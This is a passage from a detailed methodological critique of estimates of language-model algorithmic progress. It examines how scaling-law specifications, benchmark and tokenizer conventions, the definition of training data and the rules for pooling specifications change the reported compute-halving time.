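Ho and colleagues also use this test to argue against a slowdown. In their results, algorithms account for a shrinking share of performance gains over time, possibly because the transformer was a pivotal innovation and later ones mattered less. They find this explanation unconvincing because the pace, if anything, rose slightly after the 2018 cutoff, but the test is so imprecise that this is weak evidence.

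### Exponents that change over time

Better algorithms could also change how steeply loss falls with scale. In equations 14 and 15 of the model comparison, the parameter exponent becomes

α_param + α_rate · log Y

where Y is the year, and the data exponent changes in the same way. Equation 14 has no other form of progress, while equation 15 also keeps the ordinary time trends.

In March 2024, Ho and colleagues gave three reasons for calling this form of progress negligible. First, equation 14 predicted no better than the same equation without any progress (best scores of 0.0630 and 0.0631). Second, the ordinary trends in equation 15 accounted for most of the progress. Third, the fitted values of α_rate and its counterpart for data were small, generally between 0.001 and 0.01.

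How much these coefficients matter depends on how Y is measured. If Y is the calendar year, its natural logarithm rises only from 7.607 in 2012 to 7.612 in 2023, so a coefficient of 0.01 changes the exponent by just 0.00005 over the whole period. Raising the exponent of 0.068 by a third would take a coefficient of about 4 and an α_param of about −32 to offset it. An optimizer that starts near zero is unlikely to find such a solution, particularly with a penalty on large coefficients, so the test might have missed a real change. If Y instead counts years from 1 to 11, a coefficient of 0.01 raises the exponent by 0.024, about a third of its fitted value.

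The argument from prediction scores also weakened when Ho and colleagues corrected their data. In the conference version, Equation 14, in which only the exponents change, has a best score of 0.0514, compared with 0.0629 without progress and 0.0468 for the preferred model. It now achieves about 70% of the preferred model's improvement over no progress, so the data are no longer a good reason to dismiss changing exponents.

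### Retraining models with older components

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues experimented with a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and retrained the model on web text, adjusting the learning rate for each variant. They then compared the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, the lowest that every variant could reach.

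| Change | Reduction in required compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| A newer optimizer (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67-fold |
| A newer way to encode word order (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44-fold |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17-fold |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm) | 1.09-fold |
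| Newer learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05-fold |

These gains are small and do not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer with four older features. Multiplying the separate results predicts a 3.55-fold difference between it and the modern version, but they measured a 1.33-fold difference. An old component may do worse in a modern network than it did alongside other components of its time. For the same reason, a researcher who multiplies the gains reported in separate papers will overestimate total progress. Gundlach and colleagues also note that papers proposing an innovation tend to report larger gains than later comparisons do.

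The experiments omit some innovations. Gundlach and colleagues relied on other studies for their estimate of a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. They did not test improvements in data, and they left tokenizers out of their totals. A commenter on a related forum post listed 15 techniques in recent Chinese models that the paper does not cover. A member of the research team replied that innovations such as newer attention designs and the Muon optimizer matter but came after the study period, which ends in 2023.

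### Savings that grow with scale

The replacement of the LSTM by the transformer behaved differently. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−γ)

to the best results at each compute level from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. The exponent γ was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The newer components barely changed the slope, but the move from the LSTM to the transformer made it much steeper.

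To see what this does to the saving, set the two losses equal and solve for the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's:

C_LSTM / C_transformer ∝ C_transformer^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C_transformer^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies the saving by about 2.4. This matches the measured rise in the saving from 7.9-fold at the easier loss target to 29-fold at the harder one.

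The preferred model of Ho and colleagues cannot represent this pattern because it gives every design the same exponents. Their separate estimate of the transformer's contribution also keeps the exponents fixed, and it treats the transformer as lowering the loss by 4.6% at every scale. That reduction is equivalent to a 6.6-fold saving in compute at 10²² FLOP and a 7.2-fold saving at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the exponents from the retraining experiments held over that range, the saving would instead grow by a factor of about 15.

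The other large scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most extra compute for larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues took the Chinchilla scaling law as correct and calculated how much less compute the newer advice requires. Their formula gives a reduction of about 2.6-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost none at 10¹⁹ and about sevenfold at 10²³. Changing the exponents steadily from year to year would not reproduce this pattern either.

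The total gain depends on extending the fitted curves far beyond the experiments. The first version of the paper estimated that efficiency at the largest scales improved 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, with these two changes contributing a factor of 2,700. The revised version gives 3,360-fold and tests making the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held at its experimental value.

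| Projection for 2012 to 2023 | Total gain | Equivalent halving time |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 6,930-fold | 10.3 months |
| Revised version | 3,360-fold | 11.3 months |
| Revised, exponent gap 25% smaller | 485-fold | 14.8 months |
| Revised, exponent gap 25% larger | 35,860-fold | 8.7 months |

The 95% intervals for the fitted exponents are at most ±0.001, far narrower than a 25% change in the gap. Gundlach and colleagues expect most of the uncertainty to come from other sources, such as how well they tuned the models. They found little published work on scaling LSTMs, and better settings could narrow the gap with transformers. Earlier evidence is mixed. They cite studies of translation models and recurrent networks in which the design hardly affected the data exponent, and a study of speech models in which the transformer scaled better than the LSTM.

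The paper compares its totals with a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated that figure for 2014 to 2023. Over the full eleven years, a halving time of eight months implies a gain of about 93,000-fold. The revised total is therefore smaller by a factor of about 28, rather than 6.5. The halving times are much closer, and the revised estimate of 11.3 months lies within the original interval of 5 to 14 months.

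Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports the broader point that the largest advances depend on scale. In it, a University of Chicago team reports, based on a literature review and small tests, that the most important past innovations needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

### What a single halving time averages over

If savings grow with scale, the measured pace of progress depends on which models a researcher compares. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers of increasing size, all built with the same methods. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, a halving time of 17 months, but their advantage over older-style transformers that use the whole network for every token stays at twofold, so that comparison shows no progress.

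In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes applies this argument to the eight-month estimate, which he calls "mostly a weird artifact of their methodology". He imagines that developers switched to the transformer in 2018 and changed nothing else until 2025, while larger training runs made its advantage over the LSTM ten times greater. He argues that Ho and colleagues' method would count this as a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, or a halving time of about 25 months over the seven years. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, at roughly 30% a year, or a halving time of about 32 months.

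A commenter on the post doubted that the method would produce this error, because the dataset contains many post-2018 models of different sizes and dates. If later models were no better at the same compute, the commenter argued, the regression should show no progress. This is correct for a sample of only transformers with an accurately estimated exponent. But the preferred model fits the same exponents to transformers and older designs, which can create a false trend.

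Suppose training compute doubles every six months, algorithms stop improving after the switch, and the shared compute exponent is 0.080, midway between 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. The logarithm of the transformers' reducible loss falls by 0.129 a year, but the shared exponent accounts for only 0.111 of that. The remaining 0.018 looks like algorithmic progress with a halving time of about 37 months. For the LSTMs, the shared exponent is too high, which produces an equally large trend in the opposite direction. So Byrnes is right that a one-time switch can look like continuing progress, but in a mixed sample much of the measured trend may come from the switch.

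The scores from the corrected data give this account some support. Equation 16 has neither a time trend nor separate exponents for transformers. Equation 17 adds only the separate exponents and achieves about 40% of the preferred model's improvement over equation 16. Equation 13 has both and predicts better than the preferred model. Its advantage over equation 17 suggests that switching to transformers was not the only source of progress.

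Ho largely accepted the criticism in a piece for Epoch AI shortly after Byrnes's post. He acknowledged that his model made progress depend only on time, and called almost all existing estimates "misleading" because they overlook scale-dependence and improvements in data. He was less convinced by the size of the effect, since the degree of scale-dependence may change with scale. He also noted that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. He saw no clear way to compare the two sets of numbers, because they measure somewhat different things.

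The bootstrap interval does not reflect this ambiguity, because every resample has roughly the same mix of designs and the same range of compute. The interval also gives little information about the pace at a particular compute budget.

Progress at a fixed compute budget can be much slower than the average. Forethought, for example, projects a halving time of 13 months instead of 7, with most of the remaining progress coming from the transformer. The gap could be larger still if mixture-of-experts models also save more compute at larger scales. Forethought cites two studies in which they do, with estimated savings of sevenfold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. The paper uses a constant twofold gain.

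Forethought argues that this evidence could raise or lower forecasts of progress if training compute stops growing. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than the headline rate, which suggests slower progress in future. But methods that are useful only at very large scales may not yet have been discovered, so past progress at small scales is a poor guide to how many remain to be found.

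## How do benchmark, tokenizer and training-data choices change the estimate?

Every equation that Ho and colleagues compared uses each language model's loss, and nearly all also use the amount of training data. Both numbers depend partly on convention. The loss depends on the benchmark, how the tokenizer divides the text and how researchers run the test. The amount of training data depends on whether a text repeated 100 times in training counts once or 100 times. If these conventions changed between 2012 and 2023, part of the time trend attributed to better algorithms may come from those changes.

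### A separate constant for each benchmark

The same network can have very different losses on two benchmarks. In *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints* (2025), one small network had a test loss of 6.19 nats on Penn Treebank and 6.89 on WikiText-2, or perplexities of about 490 and 980. Only the network's output layer differed, because it needs one output for each word in the benchmark's vocabulary (9,999 for Penn Treebank and 33,277 for WikiText-2).

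The preferred model adjusts for such gaps with dummy variables. The variable x_PTB is 1 for a result on Penn Treebank and 0 otherwise, and x_WT2 does the same for WikiText-2. Both are 0 for WikiText-103, which serves as the baseline. The fitted equation is

L = exp[a − α_year(Y − Y₀) − α_param · ln(N/N₀)] + exp[b − β_year(Y − Y₀) − β_data · ln(D/D₀)]

with

a = a₀ + a_PTB · x_PTB + a_WT2 · x_WT2

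b = b₀ + b_PTB · x_PTB + b_WT2 · x_WT2

N₀ and D₀ are the smallest model size and dataset size in the data, and e^a and e^b replace the constants A and B. In the March 2024 version, Ho and colleagues estimated a₀ = 0.913 and b₀ = 0.771. The adjustments to a₀ and b₀ were 0.000 and 0.176 for Penn Treebank, and 0.055 and 0.095 for WikiText-2. In the reference year, the predicted loss for the smallest model and dataset is therefore e^0.913 + e^0.771 = 4.65 nats on WikiText-103, 5.07 on Penn Treebank and 5.01 on WikiText-2.

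The gaps between benchmarks shrink with scale because the adjustments multiply the penalties. With a million times as much data, the gap between Penn Treebank and WikiText-103 falls from 0.42 to 0.24 nats.

Without the adjustments, a change in the mix of benchmarks could look like progress. Suppose every early paper used Penn Treebank and every paper ten years later used WikiText-103. A gap of 0.42 nats would add about 0.04 nats a year to the trend, compared with measured progress of about 0.1 nats a year.

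The statistical evidence for separate constants is weaker than this practical argument. In the March version, the 95% intervals for all four adjustments include zero, and on the corrected data separate constants improve the best cross-validation score only from 0.0476 to 0.0468. The estimates are also hard to interpret. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 use the same test articles, and WikiText-2's smaller vocabulary should make it easier, yet its fitted penalties are higher. This may be noise, or the papers that used WikiText-2 may differ in other ways.

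Separate constants also make the data exponent, β_data, harder to estimate. Every model trained only on Penn Treebank has the same 929,000 words of training text, so the benchmark's constant absorbs the whole effect of dataset size and these models provide no information about β_data. Only models trained on a different amount of text do, and according to Ho and colleagues, later models are usually the ones with large additional datasets. The data exponent is therefore hard to separate from the time trend. The penalty on large coefficients reduces this problem by pulling the benchmark adjustments towards zero, but it also lets differences between benchmarks influence the exponent.

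### Separate trends and exponents

Equation 10 in the model comparison gives each benchmark its own time trends, and equation 11 also gives each its own exponents. Equation 11 amounts to three separate fits with six coefficients each. If the roughly 190 models were evenly divided, each fit would have about 63, and the standard errors would be about 1.7 times as large as in a fit to all of them. Each data exponent would also depend on the few models with an unusual amount of training text that were tested on that benchmark.

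A researcher who uses either equation also has to combine three halving times into one. Averaging the halving times gives a longer result than averaging the rates of progress, and weighting by the number of papers would give a third. None of these choices is obviously right, because the benchmarks matter only as samples of language in general.

Shared trends, by contrast, hide real differences between benchmarks. For example, methods that prevent overfitting may help more on Penn Treebank than on WikiText-103, which has over 100 times as much training text. Equation 10 predicts clearly better than the preferred model on the corrected data, which suggests that the trends differ.

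### How a tokenizer changes the loss

A word-level tokenizer treats each word as one token, while a subword tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces. Splitting produces more tokens, so the same total loss gives a lower average per token.

The test text of WikiText-103 contains 245,566 words, which became 270,329 subword tokens in *Megatron-LM* (2019), a paper on training very large transformers. Suppose a model has a total loss of 810,000 nats on this text:

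| Unit | Number of units | Loss per unit | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword tokens | 270,329 | 3.00 nats | 20 |
| Words | 245,566 | 3.30 nats | 27 |

The model and its predictions are the same in both rows, but the losses differ by 0.30 nats, or about three years of measured algorithmic progress.

*Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) gives the general conversion:

word perplexity = (subword perplexity)^(number of subwords / number of words)

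The exponent is 1.10 in the example above, but 1.70 for the validation text of another benchmark, PG19, with the Llama 2 tokenizer, which splits the text's 3.0 million words into 5.1 million subwords. At that ratio, a perplexity of 8 per subword is equivalent to 34 per word. No single correction factor therefore works for every text and tokenizer.

Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes avoids having to define a word. A Llama 2 token in PG19 averages 3.47 bytes, so a per-token perplexity of 8 (2.08 nats) equals 0.60 nats, or 0.86 bits, per byte. *MDL-Calibrated Significance-Gain Pair Encoding* (2026), which compares tokenizers, uses bits per character as its main measure for this reason.

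*Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019) warns that such conversions are not completely fair. They assume that information is spread evenly over the tokens, and they ignore that a subword model is given the correct first piece of a word before it predicts the rest. The total loss is still valid despite the second point, because the probability of a word is the probability of its first piece times the probabilities of the later pieces given the earlier ones. The mismatch is more serious when a word-level model only has to predict a placeholder for a rare word, while a subword model has to predict every piece of it.

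Papers that use subword tokenizers differ in whether they report perplexity per word or per subword. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) used subwords on WikiText-103 but reported perplexity per word, to match earlier work. Wang, Li and Smola, in *Language Models with Transformers* (2019), reported it per subword. Ho and colleagues cite the latter paper for a case where a subword vocabulary lowered the perplexity of an otherwise unchanged LSTM by about 30%. The change of unit alone could produce a drop that large. With 1.10 subwords per word, a perplexity of 60 per word is 41 per subword, which is 31% lower.

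### The vocabulary term

To check whether tokenizers affect the halving time, Ho and colleagues added a term for vocabulary size V to the preferred model:

L = γ · ln V + parameter penalty + data penalty

| | March 2024, median and 95% interval | Conference, median and 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) |
| With the vocabulary term | 8.0 months (4.0 to 17.1) | 5.5 months (2.6 to 11.8) |

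The two equations predict about equally well. Ho and colleagues conclude that this lends "some weight" to the view that tokenization does not substantially change their results.

The vocabulary-size check can't lend much support, because vocabulary size barely varies within each benchmark. Ho and colleagues put typical vocabularies at about 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103, though *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) gives 33,000 words for WikiText-2. Most models on a given benchmark fall into the same bar of Ho and colleagues' histogram. If every model on a benchmark had the same vocabulary, γ · ln V would be constant for that benchmark and would act as an irreducible loss, with values for the three benchmarks in the ratio 9.2 to 10.0 to 12.5. The check is therefore close to a repeat of the one that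 added an irreducible loss, which gave similar halving times of 8.8 and 5.4 months.

The γ · ln V term also has the wrong form for converting loss per word to loss per subword, because it subtracts the same amount whatever the loss, while the actual difference is proportional to the loss. With 1.10 subwords per word, the loss per subword is about 9% below the loss per word, which is 0.37 nats for a word-level loss of 4 and 0.27 for a loss of 3. Multiplying each reported loss by the number of tokens per word would correct it directly. This requires the test text and each paper's tokenizer, but no new training.

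Most results need no correction because the vocabularies are similar. The main risk comes from later models. Ho and colleagues expect the move to subwords to appear as a one-time drop in perplexity from around the release of GPT, which could exaggerate progress. Suppose that one in five models from the second half of the period had a perplexity 30% lower for this reason alone. The average log perplexity of all the later models would then be 0.07 nats lower, and a straight line fitted to the whole period would fall about 0.01 nats a year faster, a tenth of the measured trend. If half of the later models were affected, a measured halving time of 8 months would correspond to a true one of nearly 11 months.

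### Changes in how researchers run the test

Ho and colleagues list several other changes in how models are tested. The table converts each change's effect on perplexity into years of progress, using the estimate that a year of better algorithms lowers perplexity by about 10%.

| Change | Effect on perplexity | Equivalent progress | Effect on the halving time if the change became more common |
|---|---|---|---|
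| Subwords instead of words | About 30% lower in one case | 3.4 years | Looks too short |
| Undoing the word-level formatting of WikiText-103 | About 10% lower | 1 year | Looks too short |
| Larger stride | About 10% higher | −1 year | Looks too long |

The stride is how far a tester moves the model's window between predictions. The largest version of GPT-2, for example, has a window of 1,024 tokens. If the tester cuts the text into separate windows, the model has to predict the first tokens of each one with almost no context. Overlapping windows give the model more context but take more computation. In an example in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, reducing the stride from 1,024 tokens to 512 lowers a GPT-2 model's perplexity on WikiText-2 by 15%, from 19.44 to 16.44. *Megatron-LM* used a stride of only 32.

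According to Ho and colleagues, testers used larger strides as models grew, to save computation. This would have raised the perplexity of later models and hidden some progress, so changes in testing can make the halving time look too long as well as too short.

Longer context during training and testing may matter more. Ho and colleagues combined a published relation between context length and loss for Llama 2 models with rough figures for how context lengths grew. They calculated that the yearly reduction in loss from longer context was 10 to 60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress. A calculation based on Kaplan and colleagues' work gave similar results. If the measured trend includes this gain, excluding it while keeping the scaling exponents unchanged would lengthen a halving time of 8 months to between 8.9 and 20 months.

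It is debatable whether to exclude the gain from longer contexts. New algorithms made long contexts practical, and Ho and colleagues treat longer context as a possible form of algorithmic progress. But attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, needs more operations per token as the context grows. The approximation C ≈ 6ND leaves these operations out, so some of the gain may come from uncounted compute.

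The calculation also weakens their general defence that a 10% fall in perplexity each year is too large to come from changes in testing. This is convincing for formatting and stride, because papers would have to gain the full effect of such a change every year to produce this trend, but less so for context length, which they estimate could account for more than half of it.

### Models trained on the benchmark's own text

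Perplexity also depends on how closely the training text resembles the test text. Ho and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter reimplementation of GPT-3 whose WikiText perplexity was 32% lower (5.59 instead of 8.27) when its training data included Wikipedia and other high-quality text. The network and the amount of training data were the same in both cases.

The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. Developers often trained early models only on the benchmark's training set, which closely resembles the test set. They trained many later models mainly on web text, which should make those models look worse at the same scale. GPT-2's large training dataset, for example, excluded Wikipedia. Once developers routinely added Wikipedia, perplexity on WikiText would have fallen again, and the trend would include that drop as progress.

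A model may also have been trained on the test text, which lowers its loss without making it better at predicting new text. For the conference version, Ho and colleagues sorted the models by which parts of the benchmark they had been trained on. About 2% had been trained on neither the training text nor the test text, about 85% on only the training text, and the remaining 13% or so on both. When they refitted the preferred statistical model to the 85%, the halving time was 5.7 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 12.6, compared with 6.1 months and an interval of 3.3 to 11.3 for the full sample.

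The similar median is good evidence that the result is not mainly due to models trained on the test text. However, the interval in halvings per year is more than twice as wide, while losing 15% of the models should widen it by only about 8% from the smaller sample alone. The excluded models therefore probably had a large influence on the estimated trend.

The restricted sample still mixes models trained only on a benchmark's text with models that were first trained on far more text. Fine-tuning every model on the same benchmark text before testing would make the comparison fairer, but it would require access to the models themselves.

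### What counts as training data

Early language models often read the same text many times, and each complete pass is an epoch. A model that makes 500 passes through Penn Treebank processes about 465 million words, though only 929,000 of them are distinct positions in the text. Ho and colleagues tried three definitions of D:

- Dataset size counts each token in the dataset once, however often the model reads it. They use this definition for their main results.
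- Tokens seen multiplies the dataset size by the number of epochs.
- Tokens seen with diminishing returns gives less weight to repeated passes. They cite research in which the benefit of repetition drops significantly after four epochs.

Many papers do not report the number of epochs. Ho and colleagues calculated it from other training details where they could. For the remaining models, they tried both dropping the model and imputing a value of one epoch. Both columns below give medians and 95% intervals in months.

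| Definition of training data | Unknown epochs | March 2024 | Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | Not needed | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.6 to 14.8) |
| Tokens seen | Dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens seen | Assumed to be one | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Diminishing returns | Dropped | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| Diminishing returns | Assumed to be one | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

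Defining D as the number of tokens seen, including repeats, can make progress look faster because a model learns less from repeated text than from new text. Suppose an early model made 500 passes through Penn Treebank and a later one trained once on 465 million words of text with no repetition. Both have the same D, so the equation attributes the later model's lower loss to its date. If the models are the same size, the later developer did achieve a lower loss with the same compute, but by collecting more text and not necessarily by using a better algorithm.

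The March coefficients for tokens seen imply that effective data grew 23-fold each year while effective parameters shrank by 40%, which is not a believable description of research progress. Ho and colleagues are also sceptical of the tokens-seen definition because it ignores diminishing returns.

Using dataset size for D, by contrast, avoids treating repeated text as new, but 6ND then understates the early model's training compute 500-fold. Both problems arise because D is used both to predict the loss and to measure compute. An equation could use distinct or discounted tokens for the loss and all tokens seen for the compute, but none of the five variants does so.

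Dropping the models with unknown epochs removes about 90 data points in the March version and about 100 in the conference version, out of roughly 230 before the limit of three per paper. Losing that many should widen the interval by less than 50%, but in the March results the interval for tokens seen is more than four times as wide, in halvings per year, as the interval for dataset size. The remaining models may also be unrepresentative, since papers that report their training in detail could differ from the rest in date, scale or quality.

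The two published results differ in both definition and sample, so either could explain the drop from 8.4 to 3.5 months. Fitting the dataset-size definition to the same reduced sample would separate the two effects, but neither version reports that fit.

Assuming one epoch when a paper doesn't report the number keeps every model in the sample but introduces errors into D, the amount of training data. If two nearly identical models each made 500 passes over their data and only one paper says so, their recorded values of D differ by a factor of 500 although their losses are almost the same. The fit can accommodate such pairs by lowering the data exponent, which makes the estimated halving time shorter and less stable. The error is much smaller if the fit assumes diminishing returns from repeated passes, because later passes then add little to D. This may explain why, in the conference version,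 the halving time estimated with imputed epochs is 5.8 months with diminishing returns but 1.7 months without.

The interval for the 1.7-month estimate has a negative lower bound, meaning that some refits showed efficiency getting worse, so the estimate isn't evidence of very fast progress. Ho and colleagues interpret it as showing no statistically significant improvement and suggest that assuming one epoch may be a poor choice for this definition.

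The change from 9.1 to 1.7 months also shows how fragile this check is. The new median is outside the old 95% interval of 4.8 to 16.9 months, whereas the main estimate stayed within its earlier interval when Ho and colleagues corrected the data. In March they concluded that their results were "robust to this change" in definition, but in the conference version they called the estimates "highly noisy".

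Cross-validation does not settle which definition is best. An equation that accounts for epochs, assuming one where the number is unknown, scores slightly worse than the preferred model in the March version (0.0494 against 0.0486) and slightly better in the conference version (0.0456 against 0.0468). Ho and colleagues kept dataset size for simplicity and consider diminishing returns a feasible alternative. Switching between the first two definitions changes the conference estimate only from 6.1 to 5.8 months if unknown epoch counts are set to one. Dropping the models with unknown counts instead lowers it to 3.4 months, so this estimate depends more on how missing epoch counts are handled than on which of the two definitions is used.

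## How should many specifications be combined into one interval?

The estimated halving time depends on the choice of equation, time trend and data definitions, and few of these choices have a clearly right answer. A researcher can report the interval from one specification or combine several. Ho and colleagues did both, and they changed their headline result from one to the other between the two versions of their paper.

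### How 5 to 14 months became 2 to 22

For their pooled estimate, Ho and colleagues put the bootstrap halving times from several specifications into one list and read off its percentiles. All figures are in months:

| | March 2024, 95% | Conference, 95% | Conference, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (about 2.4 to 14.8) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Pooled estimate | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |

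Four changes separate the two headlines. Ho and colleagues reviewed their data a second time and corrected errors, adopted a new pooling rule, switched from 95% to 90% intervals, and put the pooled range in the abstract in place of the preferred model's. Making the changes one after another shows how much each contributes:

| Change | Range in months | Slow end divided by fast end |
|---|---|---|
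| March headline (preferred model, 95%) | 4.5 to 14.3 | 3.2 |
| Use the pooled estimate instead | 1.5 to 17.6 | 11.7 |
| Correct the data and change the pooling rule | 0.9 to 24.6 | 27.3 |
| Report 90% instead of 95% | 1.7 to 22.5 | 13.2 |

The largest proportional change required no new analysis. The range of 1.5 to 17.6 months was already in the body of the March version as a robustness check, so anyone who read past the abstract could see that the estimated halving time depended heavily on the specification.

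The effects of the corrected data and the new pooling rule are harder to separate, because neither version applies the old rule to the new data. But the pooling rule doesn't affect the preferred model, and the fast end of that model's interval fell from 4.5 to about 2.4 months after the correction, while its slow end hardly moved. The slow end of the pooled range rose from 17.6 to 24.6 months. The corrected data therefore probably explain much of the change at the fast end, and the new rule most of the change at the slow end.

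The updated data are only part of the reason the interval widened, though Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, attributes the change to them. The central estimate stayed at 8 months, as Ho notes, but only because the headline switched to the pooled result. If Ho and colleagues had kept reporting the preferred model, the new headline would have been 6 months, with a 95% interval of 2 to 15. Ho also reports that Whitfill found a bug in the code, which hardly changed the numbers.

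The conference version also labels the range of 1.7 to 22.5 months inconsistently, as a 95% interval in one passage and a 90% interval in the abstract and an appendix. The 90% label is almost certainly correct, because a footnote comparing the new results with the old 95% intervals gives a wider pooled range of 0.9 to 24.6 months.

### The two pooling rules

In March, Ho and colleagues pooled the ten combinations of equation and regularization strength with the best cross-validation scores. This rule can count one equation several times. According to the published scores, the ten came from only five of the 15 candidate equations. Equation 10 took three places, the preferred model and equation 15 took two each, and equations 8 and 12 took one each. The preferred model and equation 12 tied for the remaining place.

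For the conference version, Ho and colleagues instead pooled across equations, using each one once at its best regularization strength, which they say was meant to better represent the uncertainty between models. The plot of the new pool contains 13 equations. They left out equation 14, in which only the scaling exponents change, because they consider that form of progress negligible. Equation 2, which has the second-worst score, is also missing.

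If every entry contributes the same number of refits, the preferred model's share of the pool fell from at least 20% to about 8%. Unlike the old pool, the new one also includes equations in which all progress comes through parameters (equations 3 and 9). Such equations tend to imply longer halving times, so adding them may have raised the upper end of the interval.

The rule matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose equation A gives halving times spread evenly between 6 and 10 months, B between 8 and 12, and C between 12 and 20. A has the three best scores, at three different regularization strengths, followed by B and then C. A researcher who pools the four best combinations of equation and regularization strength counts A three times and leaves out C, while one who uses each equation once gives all three equal weight.

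| What goes into the pool | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 8.0 months | 6.2 to 9.8 |
| B alone | 10.0 months | 8.2 to 11.8 |
| C alone | 16.0 months | 12.4 to 19.6 |
| Four best combinations (A, A, A, B) | 8.5 months | 6.3 to 11.2 |
| Each equation once (A, B, C) | 10.0 months | 6.6 to 18.8 |

Both pools use the same data and refits, but the second range is two and a half times as wide. However, counting an equation more than once does not always narrow the range. If the top three places were all C and the fourth were A, the pool of four would have a median of 14.7 months and a range of 6.8 to 19.5, slightly wider than the range from using each equation once.

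Using each equation once is the better rule, because fitting one equation with three regularization strengths does not produce three independent accounts of how algorithms improve. But the rule still counts near-duplicate equations separately if they are listed under different numbers. If the researcher adds a fourth equation that behaves just like A, the median falls from 10.0 to 9.3 months, even though the new equation adds no information. Many of the 13 equations are closely related, and several are special cases of others.

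### Why the pooled range is not a confidence interval

The "90%" in the pooled range is the share of refits that fall between the two bounds. It is not the share of repeated samples in which the range would contain the true value. That share depends on which equations are wrong and in which direction.

Suppose that one of the 13 equations is right and the other 12 all give halving times much too short. The right equation supplies 7.7% of the refits, and these have the longest halving times in the pool. The upper bound excludes the longest 5% of the pool, which is 65% of the right equation's refits. The bound therefore lies at the 35th percentile of those refits, below the right equation's estimate. With normal errors, this "90%" range would include the true value only about 35% of the time.

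The pooled range can also be too wide. If half of the wrong equations give halving times that are too short and the other half give times that are too long, the range will contain the true halving time almost every time.

Agreement between the equations is also weak evidence against errors they share. All 13 use the same papers, and the selection bias that Whitfill describes could affect them all. If it shortens all the estimated halving times, the pool shifts down without becoming wider.

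### One preferred equation or equal weights

If a report gives only the preferred model's interval, the interval is easy to interpret. It measures sampling error under one stated equation, which readers can examine and reject. But it will usually be too narrow to cover all the uncertainty, especially when the researcher chose the equation after seeing how well it fitted the same data.

Equal weights are simple and less prone to overfitting, since small differences in prediction scores don't affect them. That is an advantage here because the scores are noisy and the ranking changed when Ho and colleagues corrected their data.

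However, a reader can interpret the pooled range as a probability statement only by treating each equation's weight as the probability that the equation is right. Five of the 13 equations use the same constants A and B for all three benchmarks, so equal weights imply a 38% probability that the constants are the same across benchmarks. Few researchers would choose that number deliberately, and it depends on how many variants of each kind Ho and colleagues happened to write down. A researcher could instead divide the weight equally between families of equations and then equally within each family, but would still have to define the families.

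### Weights from predictive accuracy

Another option is to give more weight to equations that predict better. In stacking, a researcher chooses the weights so that the combined prediction is as accurate as possible for language models left out of the fit. The weights w_k minimize

Σ_i (L_i − Σ_k w_k · L̂_ki)²

where L_i is the actual loss of language model i and L̂_ki is equation k's prediction for it when fitted without it. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. Stacking deals well with near-duplicates. If two equations make almost the same predictions, adding the second barely improves the combination, so the two divide a weight between them instead of doubling it.

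When equations make almost the same predictions, stacking divides the weight between them almost arbitrarily, even if their halving times are very different. If one gives 7 months and another 19, the combined halving time could be anywhere in between.

Bayesian model averaging starts with a prior probability for each equation and multiplies it by the probability of the observed data under that equation. A rough version with equal priors and normal, independent errors can use the cross-validation scores:

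weight of equation k ∝ (score_k)^(−n/2)

Here n is the number of language models, about 190. In the March version, the best scores of equation 10 and the preferred model were 0.0485 and 0.0486, so equation 10 would get about 1.2 times the preferred model's weight. With the corrected data, the scores are 0.0422 and 0.0468, and equation 10 would get about 18,000 times the preferred model's weight. It would then have roughly 95% of the total weight, and the average would be almost the same as the estimate from equation 10 alone.

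That is far too confident, because the formula ignores the correlation between models from the same paper. Bayesian averaging also assumes that one of the candidates is true. If all of them are approximations, it can still put nearly all the weight on one as the dataset grows. Stacking does not make this assumption, which is a good reason to prefer it when the aim is prediction.

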